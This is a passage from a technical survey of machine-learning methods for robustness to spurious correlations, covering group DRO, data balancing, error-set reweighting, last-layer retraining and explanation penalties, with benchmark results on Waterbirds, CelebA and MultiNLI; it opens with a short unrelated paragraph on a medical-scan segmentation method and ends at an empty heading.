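MaskGen marks out organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans using both the raw image and features from a fixed model whose output changes little between scanners. During training, some of the input channels are hidden at random so that MaskGen cannot depend on the raw image alone. The best masked combination beat the fixed model's features alone on all six datasets, by between 0.5 and 5.9 points of Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct region on a scale of 0 to 100. Without masking, adding the raw image helped on three datasets and hurt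 on the other three.

The margins are slightly biased toward MaskGen because they compare the best of three masking rates with a single alternative on the same validation data. The stable features also come from one model, which may have lost core information along with scanner effects.

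## Group distributionally robust optimization

If a developer knows which feature is spurious and can record its value for every example, they can use group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead of inferring the feature from differences between environments. Group DRO uses the recorded values to divide the examples into groups and trains the model to do as well as possible on the group where it performs worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the method work for large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

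### The objective and the algorithm

Let L_g(θ) be the expected loss on group g, which in practice means the average over its training examples. Under ERM, a group's influence on the model is proportional to its size. Group DRO ignores size and solves

minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

The same objective has a second form. Give each group a weight q_g, with the weights non-negative and summing to 1. For a fixed model, the weighted sum of group losses is largest when all the weight sits on the worst group, so

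max over g of L_g(θ) = max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

Each choice of q gives the group proportions of a possible test set. Minimizing the worst group's loss therefore protects the model against any change in these proportions, but not against a new group or a change within an existing one.

The second form also suggests an algorithm, because the weights can change a little at a time. Training starts with equal weights and repeats two steps:

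1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η_q L_g), then divide all the weights by their sum.
2. Move the parameters by η_θ against the gradient of Σ_g q_g L_g.

On large datasets, each round uses only one example or a small batch, and the running time is within 5% of ordinary training.

### Three updates by hand

In the example of the thousand labelled answers, the score is f = w₁c + w₂(2s) and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−yf)). If ordinary training has so far reached w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.9, which are in the ratio that its first step produces, a correct sourced answer scores 2.3 and a correct unsourced one scores −1.3. The loss is then 0.10 for each of the two groups of 475 answers and 1.54 for each of the two groups of 25.

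With deliberately large steps (η_q = 1 and η_θ = 0.5), group DRO proceeds as follows:

| | Weight, each large group | Weight, each small group | w₁ | w₂ | Loss, large groups | Loss, small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.54 |
| Update 1 | 0.095 | 0.405 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Update 2 | 0.071 | 0.429 | 1.03 | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Update 3 | 0.075 | 0.425 | 1.15 | −0.22 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

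In the first update, the small groups' weights grow by a factor of e^1.54 ≈ 4.7 before rescaling, and the large groups' by only 1.1. The gradient step then cuts the model's weight on sourcing from 0.90 to 0.28, and every answer's score now has the correct sign. An ERM step of the same size from the same starting point would have raised the weight on sourcing to 0.95.

After the second update, the large groups have the higher loss, so the third update starts to shift weight back to them. But the group weights lag behind the losses, and w₂ falls to −0.33 at the fifth update before it turns back. Sagawa and colleagues' convergence proof allows for this overshooting because it concerns the average of all the models produced during training. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

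Small groups are easier to overfit, so their test loss exceeds their training loss by more. As an optional correction, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 1, the addition is 0.05 for a group of 475 answers and 0.20 for a group of 25, so the adjusted losses are equal only when the small group's training loss is 0.15 lower.

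### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Three datasets from the 2019 experiments became the standard tests. For Waterbirds, the researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. CelebA has 162,770 training images of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 images. MultiNLI is the inference dataset that earlier sections called MNLI. Its spurious feature is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the hypothesis, which usually goes with a contradiction. The three labels and two values of the feature make six groups, the smallest of which has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

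Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image classifier, and BERT in three ways: with the usual settings until the model fitted the training data, with a much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters, and with training stopped early. The table gives average and then worst-group test accuracy, in percent:

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | ERM | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 82.5 / 65.7 |
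| Usual settings | Group DRO | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 95.7 / 21.3 | 95.8 / 37.8 | – |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 96.6 / 84.6 | 93.5 / 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 93.8 / 6.7 | 94.6 / 25.0 | 82.8 / 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 93.2 / 86.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

With the usual settings, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA and barely improved it on MultiNLI. With either a stronger penalty or early stopping, it gained tens of points on the image tasks, while average accuracy fell by at most three points. A stronger penalty did not help BERT, so the MultiNLI result depends on early stopping. Adjusting for group size raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds further, from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy by about three points.

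### Why a perfect fit disables the objective

A large network can reduce the loss on every training example to nearly zero. The largest group loss and any weighted average of the group losses are then nearly zero too, so ERM's solution is already close to optimal for group DRO. The group weights also nearly stop changing, because each update multiplies them all by about e⁰ = 1. The poor worst-group accuracy comes entirely from the gap between training and test performance, which the objective doesn't measure.

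In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that ERM, reweighting and group DRO all end at the same linear model if they start from the same parameters and reach zero training loss. The proof assumes squared loss, more parameters than training examples, and linearly independent inputs. Each training step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters, so the total change is also such a sum, whatever the weights. Only one such sum gives a model that fits every label. The result extends to very wide networks, whose kernel hardly changes during training. Zhai and colleagues also show that adding a penalty doesn't help unless it is strong enough to lower training performance noticeably.

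Real networks have finite width and finite training time, which may be why group DRO still gained 17 points on Waterbirds without extra regularization.

Strong regularization works because it prevents the model from fitting every training example well, so the training objective determines which examples are fit poorly. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM fit the rare birds poorly, and its worst-group training accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularization also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carries over to new images. Without group DRO, the same regularization lowers worst-group accuracy.

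### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting and subsampling are simpler alternatives to group DRO. Reweighting gives every group the same fixed total weight, and subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest.

Reweighting and subsampling affect large models very differently, although the two methods look equivalent. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA. With reweighting, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and the widest, which fitted the training data perfectly, exceeded 60%. With subsampling, wider networks had lower worst-group error, and the best reached 15.1% using only 3.4% of the training data.

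Their explanation is that a large model tends towards the solution that requires it to memorize the fewest examples. Suppose a grader can recognize correctness in 90% of the thousand answers. It must memorize the other 100 if it relies on correctness, but only the 50 exceptions if it relies on sourcing, so it tends to rely on sourcing. Reweighting doesn't change these numbers. Subsampling to 25 answers per group leaves 100 answers, of which the grader must memorize 50 if it relies on sourcing but only about 10 if it relies on correctness. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with many noise features, where memorizing more examples requires larger weights.

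Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, then compared all the methods after careful tuning, with 50 random combinations of settings for each. They added CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracies, in percent:

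| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and a pass through the subsampled data takes 5 minutes instead of 39. Subsampling is also the only method that needs little regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularized models, subsampling lost 1.5 points, group DRO lost 10.3, and reweighting lost 12.

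MultiNLI is different because only 7% of its hypotheses contain a negation word. Balancing the groups discards or down-weights most of the data to remove a correlation that affects only a small part of it. Group DRO raises a group's weight only while that group's loss is high, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is why it does better on MultiNLI.

If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same model as group DRO, but a developer would have to solve the group DRO problem first to find them. For other losses, such weights may not exist. In the 2019 paper's two-example illustration of this, group DRO keeps the worst loss to 0.6, while every fixed weighting selects a model whose worst loss is 1.0.

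Exact balance isn't essential either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated an ideal linear classifier's accuracy on balanced test data for more than 100,000 combinations of group proportions in the training data. Balanced training data gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the combinations gave 91.8% or more, including some far from balanced. A developer collecting new data may therefore have cheaper options than gathering the same number of examples for every group.

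Balancing the class labels alone requires no group labels, but it is unreliable. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that giving the rarer class more weight worked at first on CelebA and CivilComments but collapsed in long training runs. They attribute the collapse to overfitting to the few examples in the smallest group. Removing examples of the more common class helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, where it cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

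### The cost of naming the groups

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example. It also needs group labels on the validation data, to choose the penalty, the stopping time and C. Idrissi and colleagues found that the validation labels matter more. When they chose settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, group DRO's score fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. ERM, trained without group labels but tuned by worst-group validation accuracy, reached 73.5%. Methods that infer the groups can reduce the need for group labels in training, but many still use them for validation.

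The number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no feature the developer adds. If the developer of the answer grader also adds length, formatting and flattery, the thousand answers fall into 32 groups. The 50 exceptions to the sourcing rule are spread over 16 of those groups, with about three answers in each, too few for a model to learn much from under any weighting scheme.

With more data, the method still helps when the groups are poorly chosen. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method used the original groups and 37.8% for ERM.

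Wrong labels are harder to tolerate, because they end up in the groups that get the most weight. Suppose a weak supervisor mislabels 5% of the thousand answers at random. About 24 of the 475 correct sourced answers are then labelled "bad". The group of sourced answers labelled "bad" also contains about 24 that are actually incorrect, so half of its labels are wrong. If a model could score each of the four kinds of answer separately, ERM would train it to give a correct sourced answer a 95% chance of being good. Group DRO would lower that to about 62% to reduce the loss on the half-mislabelled group. The model would still rank the answers in the same order, but random errors that ERM would average out would make it much less confident.

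### Leaving a group out

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, examine what happens when the developer's list is incomplete. They consider a population divided into at least two groups, each with some members, and a model h that minimizes the average loss over the whole population. Their Proposition 3.3 states that there is at least one group whose omission from group DRO's objective has one of two consequences:

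- h is also optimal for the incomplete objective, so group DRO offers no guaranteed improvement over ERM; or
- some model that is optimal for the incomplete objective has a higher loss than h on the omitted group.

For a small example, let a developer choose between two graders for three equally common kinds of question:

| | History | Science | Law | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 10% | 30% | 10% | 16.7% |
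| Grader B | 20% | 20% | 40% | 26.7% |

ERM selects A. Group DRO with all three groups also selects A, whose worst group error is 30% against B's 40%. If nobody has marked the law questions as a group, the worst group errors become 30% for A and 20% for B. Group DRO then selects B, and the error on law questions rises from 10% to 40%.

The proof uses the fact that any model whose group losses differ from those of h must do worse than h on some group, since otherwise its average loss would be lower than the minimum. If group DRO with the full list selects such a model, leaving out the group on which it does worse removes the only term that limited its loss on that group.

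This is an existence result, and Gourabathina and colleagues say that omitting a group does not necessarily cause harm. The result also assumes that the omitted group does not overlap with the listed groups. Examples with an unrecorded feature are usually spread across the recorded groups, so they still count towards those groups' losses.

In experiments on synthetic data, group DRO did worse than ERM on a group missing from its list in all 12 reported settings, by 6 to 40 points. The missing group got zero weight, and its spurious correlations ran opposite to those of the listed groups. On real data with partial lists, group DRO did much better than ERM. With only one identity category known in CivilComments, worst-group accuracy over all identities was 63% to 67% for group DRO and 48% for ERM. On chest X-rays with only race or only gender known, worst-group accuracy over the combined groups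 was about 70% for group DRO and 42% for ERM. An incomplete list seems useful in practice, even though it guarantees nothing for the groups it omits.

### Shifts inside a group

Even with a complete list of groups, group DRO assumes that each group looks the same at test time as in training. This is doubtful for the smallest groups, since 56 photographs can't represent every waterbird on land.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, widen the set of test distributions for which training minimizes the worst-case loss. In group DRO, this set contains every mixture Σ q_g P_g of the training groups' distributions P_g. In the hierarchical version, it contains every mixture Σ q_g Q_g, where each Q_g may be any distribution within a distance ε_g of P_g. This distance is ε_g = ε/√n_g, so it is larger for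 smaller groups, by the same rule as the adjustment for group size. In the running example, it is 4.4 times as large for a group of 25 answers as for a group of 475.

Distance is measured between the network's internal features just before its last layer, and a shift must not change an example's label. The algorithm adds one step to group DRO: before updating the group weights, it moves each example's features in the direction that most increases the loss, and pulls them back if they have moved further than ε_g. It then updates the group weights and the parameters using the loss on the shifted features. Group-conditional DRO, an earlier method from 2021 described in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), also works within groups but only reweights their existing examples. Shifted features can represent inputs that are missing from the training data.

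To test this, Jo and colleagues changed the makeup of the smallest group between training and testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8% on the shifted data, compared with 89.3% on the original data. The hierarchical method scored 72.1% on the shifted data and 90.4% on the original. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were ducks and similar waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. There, the hierarchical method improved on Group DRO by only two points, from 91.7% to 93.7%.

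The developer doesn't have to predict which shift will occur but does have to choose the radius ε, and the model's features determine which changes count as small. If the model represents glasses as a large change to a face, a small radius will not cover them. A larger radius may also cover changes that should alter the label.

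## Worst-group training when group labels are missing

Group DRO and the balancing methods need someone to record the spurious feature for every training example. Several methods reduce this labeling work by training an ordinary model first and using its mistakes to guess the groups. If that model has learned the rule "sourced means good", it misclassifies exactly the 50 of the thousand answers that make up the two small groups. A developer can then give those answers more weight without ever having thought about citations.

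### Why mistakes might mark the small groups

The approach works only if the model learns the spurious feature before the core one. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Learning from Failure*, using a version of Colored MNIST in which 99% of the training images of each digit had that digit's usual colour. The loss on those images soon fell to nearly zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later. On test images with no link between digit and colour, the model scored 50%, compared with 96% for a model trained without the correlation.

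When the researchers reversed the task, making colour the label and the digit the spurious feature, the same correlation barely reduced accuracy (99.97% against 100%). Colour is easier to learn than shape, so the model did not need to use the digit.

### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side. The first should rely on the spurious feature as heavily as possible, so it uses a loss that favours easy examples. If p is the probability the network gives to an example's label, the loss is

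(1 − p^q) / q

and its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one at p = 0.1 keeps 20%.

The second network uses cross-entropy but gives each example the weight

W = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on that example. Suppose the first network gives a typical answer's label a probability of 95% and the second gives it 70%. The losses are 0.05 and 0.36, so the weight is 0.13. For an exception with probabilities of 5% and 30%, the losses are 3.00 and 1.20, and the weight is 0.71.

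On the digits, this raised accuracy from 50% to 74%, slightly above group DRO's 71%. Training the first network with ordinary cross-entropy removed the gain, because that network partly learned the digits too and its mistakes no longer identified the exceptions.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure:

1. Train a model with ERM and stop early, after T passes through the data.
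2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new model with ERM on data in which each member of the error set appears λ times.

Early stopping matters because a network that fits every training example has an empty error set.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of it. The rates that Liu and colleagues report for each group imply that about 27% of the set were landbirds on water and 53% were waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. Waterbirds are only 23% of the training images, and an early model apparently predicts "landbird" too often.

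Removing the waterbirds on water, which were not meant to be in the error set, lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with another from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. Just Train Twice therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, and some of its benefit comes from correcting class imbalance.

### Correct-n-Contrast

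*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses the first model's predictions to change the similarity between examples. For each training example (the anchor), the method samples positives, which have the same label as the anchor but a different prediction from the first model, and negatives, which have a different label but the same prediction. If the first model follows "sourced means good" and the anchor is a correct sourced answer, its positives are correct unsourced answers and its negatives are incorrect sourced ones.

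Let z be the anchor's representation just before the last layer, scaled to length 1, and let z⁺ and z⁻ be those of its partners. For each positive, training minimizes

−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (Σ exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ)) ]

where the sums run over all the positives and negatives and τ is a constant. An ordinary classification loss accompanies this term. The gradient of a model's output with respect to its last-layer weights is the unscaled representation, so the inner products in this loss are closely related to the last layer's share of the kernel K.

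In the toy model, the representation is (c, 2s) scaled to length 1. The anchor's inner product is −0.6 with a correct unsourced answer and +0.6 with an incorrect sourced one. With one partner of each kind and τ = 1, the loss is 1.46. If training shrinks the factor on sourcing from 2 to 0.5, the inner products become +0.6 and −0.6, respectively, and the loss falls to 0.26.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, within a class, the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss is at most

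B·C₁·(distance between groups) + C₂·√(8 ln(k/δ) / n)

The distance is the average distance between the representations of examples from two different groups, using the pair of groups that are furthest apart. B limits the last layer's weights, C₁ limits how fast the loss can change, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. The class has k groups, the smallest of which has n examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For a group of 25 answers at 95% confidence, the second term is 1.09 C₂, which is more than the largest possible loss, so the theorem guarantees nothing for groups that small, though it is still a reason to try the method.

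The experiments are better evidence. Correct-n-Contrast reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. When the researchers chose partners by label alone, worst-group accuracy was only 62.3% and 61.5%, so the benefit depends on the first model's predictions. Those predictions need not be perfect, since they matched the background in 94.7% of the Waterbirds images and gender in 84.0% of the CelebA images.

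Large errors do lower worst-group accuracy. On a five-class Colored MNIST, Zhang and colleagues gave the method the true colours, then replaced them at random with probability 25%. The method's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2%, and Just Train Twice's fell from 78.4% to 43.6%. Learning from Failure scored 0% in their main experiment on this dataset, the same as ERM.

### Retraining only the last layer

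Changing the whole representation may be unnecessary. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each model on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracies, in percent:

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
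| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the model trained on data with no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background could recognize birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. Its features contained information about the bird, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

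Some of those features probably came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which ResNet-50 had already been trained. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit (0 or 1) in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the easy digit matched the label every time, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A linear classifier on the network's features could still identify the object in the bottom half if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. It did much worse with photographs of cars and trucks, so a core feature can be missing from the representation if it is hard enough to learn.

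Their method, deep feature reweighting, freezes the trained network, discards its last layer and fits a new one on a small dataset with equal-sized groups. In the toy model, this changes only the weights on the features c and 2s.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation data, where the smallest group has 133 images in Waterbirds and 182 in CelebA. Four groups of that size total 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA, far fewer than group DRO needs. But to find the 182 blond men in CelebA, someone has to check the gender of all 3,056 blond people in the validation set.

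Reusing the training data to fit the last layer works less well than using held-out data. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), who independently developed a similar method in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, found that a network's features separate the small groups better on new images than on its training images, which it may have memorized. In Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), *ProME*, a last layer scored 73.8% on Waterbirds when fitted on balanced training images and 92.5% when fitted on balanced validation images. Some of that difference is due to the amount of data, since the smallest training group has only 56 images. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the scores were 87.6% and 89.4%.

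A retrained last layer can use only the features that earlier layers pass to it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy by selecting features from all layers. Classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to rely more on texture than on shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified images by shape 21% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34% by retraining the last layer on images without their normal texture, while training the whole network on those images gave 81%.

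### Disagreement in place of group labels

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tried to remove the need for a group-balanced set. Balancing only the classes was enough on Waterbirds, giving 92.6% worst-group accuracy, but half the birds in each class of the validation set already appear on each background. On CelebA, where the validation data are as skewed as the training data, the same procedure gave 73.7%.

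Their method SELF (selective last-layer finetuning) chooses more useful examples. It collects held-out inputs on which the fully trained network disagrees with a copy saved early in training. The early copy relies more on easily learned patterns, so the disagreements should include many exceptions to those patterns. A person labels only those inputs, sometimes as few as 20, and the developer fine-tunes the last layer on them. SELF scored 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA.

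SELF still uses group labels to choose its settings, although LaBonte and colleagues report that 1% of the usual number is enough. The method is attractive for a weak supervisor because it uses the models to select which inputs to label carefully.

### Group discovery in 2026

Recent methods try to find the groups without any group labels, even for tuning. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) make the guessed groups part of the classifier. After a first round of training, their neural classification tree splits each class into an easy branch for the examples it got right and a hard branch for the rest. It then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and can split again. They choose the tree's depth using its worst accuracy on the groups it has found.

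The hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water, 74% of the waterbirds on land and 73% of the blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. On a digit task where the small group consisted of rare 8s, the tree did no better than ERM (93.7% against 93.9%). Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the split fails if the small groups are easy to learn, and they tested only images.

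*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) removes the need to stop the first model at the right moment by blurring each training image and checking whether the fully trained model's prediction changes. On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of the exceptions and 6% of the other images. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images were exceptions, but rebalancing with the flagged images still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true groups gave 85.8%.

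Kumar attributes the signal to memorization, arguing that the network fits exceptions one at a time, so its predictions on them are fragile. A less general explanation is that the blur, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes and colours, may erase the bird and leave the background. If so, choosing a blur assumes that the spurious feature is the coarser one. The experiment used one dataset, one random seed and one blur strength, and cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

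ProME, the method of Wang and colleagues, measures how much closer an example's representation is to its own class's average than to the other class's. It splits the data at the median of this measure into two environments, trains with the penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx, and fits a new last layer on group-labelled validation data. A median split is crude when exceptions are rare. In the running example, at most 50 of the 500 answers in the less typical half would be exceptions.

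### What the group labels contribute

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Most figures come from the paper that introduced the method, but those for Learning from Failure and group DRO come from Liu and colleagues, those for ERM from Kirichenko and colleagues, and those for XRM from Wang and colleagues. XRM infers environments from the confident mistakes that two networks make on each other's training data.

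| Method | Group labels in training data | Use of group labels in validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| Blur test | no | none | 80.8 | – | – |
| Classification tree | no | none | 88.0 | 86.1 | – |
| XRM with group DRO | no | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | – |
| Learning from Failure | no | tuning | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 |
| Just Train Twice | no | tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
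| Correct-n-Contrast | no | tuning | 88.5 | 88.8 | – |
| SELF | no | tuning | 93.0 | 83.9 | 70.7 |
| Deep feature reweighting | no | fitting and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |
| ProME | no | fitting and tuning | 93.1 | 89.3 | – |
| Group DRO | yes | tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

The older methods depend on group labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. Both methods then did worse than ERM tuned by worst-group accuracy, which scored 72.6% and 47.2% in the same paper.

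Tuning helps ERM too. LaBonte and colleagues quote scores for Just Train Twice from a comparison by Idrissi and colleagues: 85.6% on Waterbirds, 75.6% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI. ERM, tuned just as carefully, scored within 0.1 points of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and four points higher on CelebA. On this evidence, the second round of training adds little to a well-tuned first round.

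ProME shows the same dependence at the fitting stage. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of its first stage on Waterbirds, including one without any invariance penalty. Before they fitted a new last layer, the versions scored between 69.0% and 81.2%. Afterwards they scored between 90.3% and 91.6%, and the version without the penalty did slightly better than the standard one. With the group-labelled validation data, the method of finding environments made almost no difference to the scores.

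Just Train Twice needs few group labels. It still scored 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on 119 validation images, about 13 of them waterbirds on land. With half as many images, it scored 76.0%. This takes less labelling work than group DRO, but the developer must still know that the background is the spurious feature in order to label it.

XRM and the classification tree are the best evidence that this knowledge isn't needed. Waterbirds and CelebA are favourable tests for them because each has one well-known spurious feature that a network learns easily.

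### Wrong labels look like exceptions

All the methods that use a first model's mistakes assume that the training labels are right. Suppose the first model follows "sourced means good" exactly, and a weak supervisor mislabels some of the thousand answers at random. A typical answer with a wrong label now counts as a mistake, and an exception with a wrong label doesn't. The expected numbers are:

| Wrong labels | Exceptions in error set | Mislabelled typical answers in error set | Share of exceptions |
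|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% |

Garg and colleagues derive the same formula for a different kind of noise, a first model that departs from the spurious rule at a rate ε. If typical examples make up a share ρ of the data, the share of exceptions among its errors is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

Random label errors have the same effect as ε.

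Extra weight then makes the wrong labels more influential, as it does in group DRO. If 5% of labels are wrong and each error counts 19 times, the 24 or so correct sourced answers labelled "bad" weigh about as much as the 451 labelled "good". The same happens among incorrect unsourced answers, so a model that can score each kind of answer separately would favour neither label on 95% of the data. A smaller weight avoids this, but choosing it requires validation data with reliable labels.

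Correct-n-Contrast has a similar problem. For an incorrect unsourced answer, the positives are sourced answers labeled "bad". At 5% noise, half of those are correct, so training pulls correct and incorrect answers together.

Waiting until later in training doesn't obviously help. Nam and colleagues compare their finding with earlier work showing that networks also learn randomly labelled examples late. If Kumar is right that memorized examples are fragile, mislabelled ones should be fragile too. If the supervisor's errors depend on sourcing rather than being random, the first model may make no mistakes. That case needs separate treatment.

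SELF is less exposed to random label errors because it selects held-out inputs by comparing two models, without using the inputs' labels. If the early copy follows sourcing and the final network has learned to recognize correctness, they disagree on inputs where sourcing and correctness differ, and a supervisor who errs at random 5% of the time labels 95% of those inputs correctly. This works only if the final network learned correctness from the noisy training labels.

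## Penalizing explanations that point to the wrong evidence

A supervisor who labels an input can also mark which parts of it are relevant to the label, an annotation known as a rationale. A developer can then compare the rationale with the parts of the input that affect the model's output and train the model to reduce the mismatch.

### Attributions and the gradient penalty

An input attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it affects the model's output. The simplest attribution is the input gradient ∂f/∂x_d, which measures how fast the output changes as feature d changes. (The gradients in the kernel K were taken with respect to the model's parameters instead.) Methods that train on attributions minimize

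prediction loss + λ · explanation loss

where the explanation loss measures how far the attributions depart from the rationale.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, set A_nd to 1 if an annotator marks feature d of example n as irrelevant, and to 0 otherwise. Apart from an ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters, their loss is

Σₙ [ −log p(yₙ | xₙ) + λ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p(k | xₙ) )² ]

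where k runs over the possible labels. They shrink the gradients of irrelevant features and leave the relevant ones alone, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. With two labels, the inner derivative works out as (1 − 2p) ∂f/∂x_d, where f is the log-odds and p the probability of one label, so the penalty vanishes on inputs where the model is undecided.

The linear grader of the thousand answers, f = w₁c + w₂(2s), has the same gradient with respect to sourcing, 2w₂, at every answer. Marking sourcing as irrelevant in a few answers therefore reduces the grader's reliance on it in all of them.

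The main experiment used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that each have a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade encodes the digit in training but is random in testing. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing, compared with 96% on digits without squares. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to that baseline.

They also built small images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalizing reliance on the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. This required about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated images.

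Validation data often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so the researchers suggest choosing λ by raising it until the two parts of the loss are about equal. This procedure requires no group labels or data from elsewhere. On their data, a λ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference.

### Contextual decomposition

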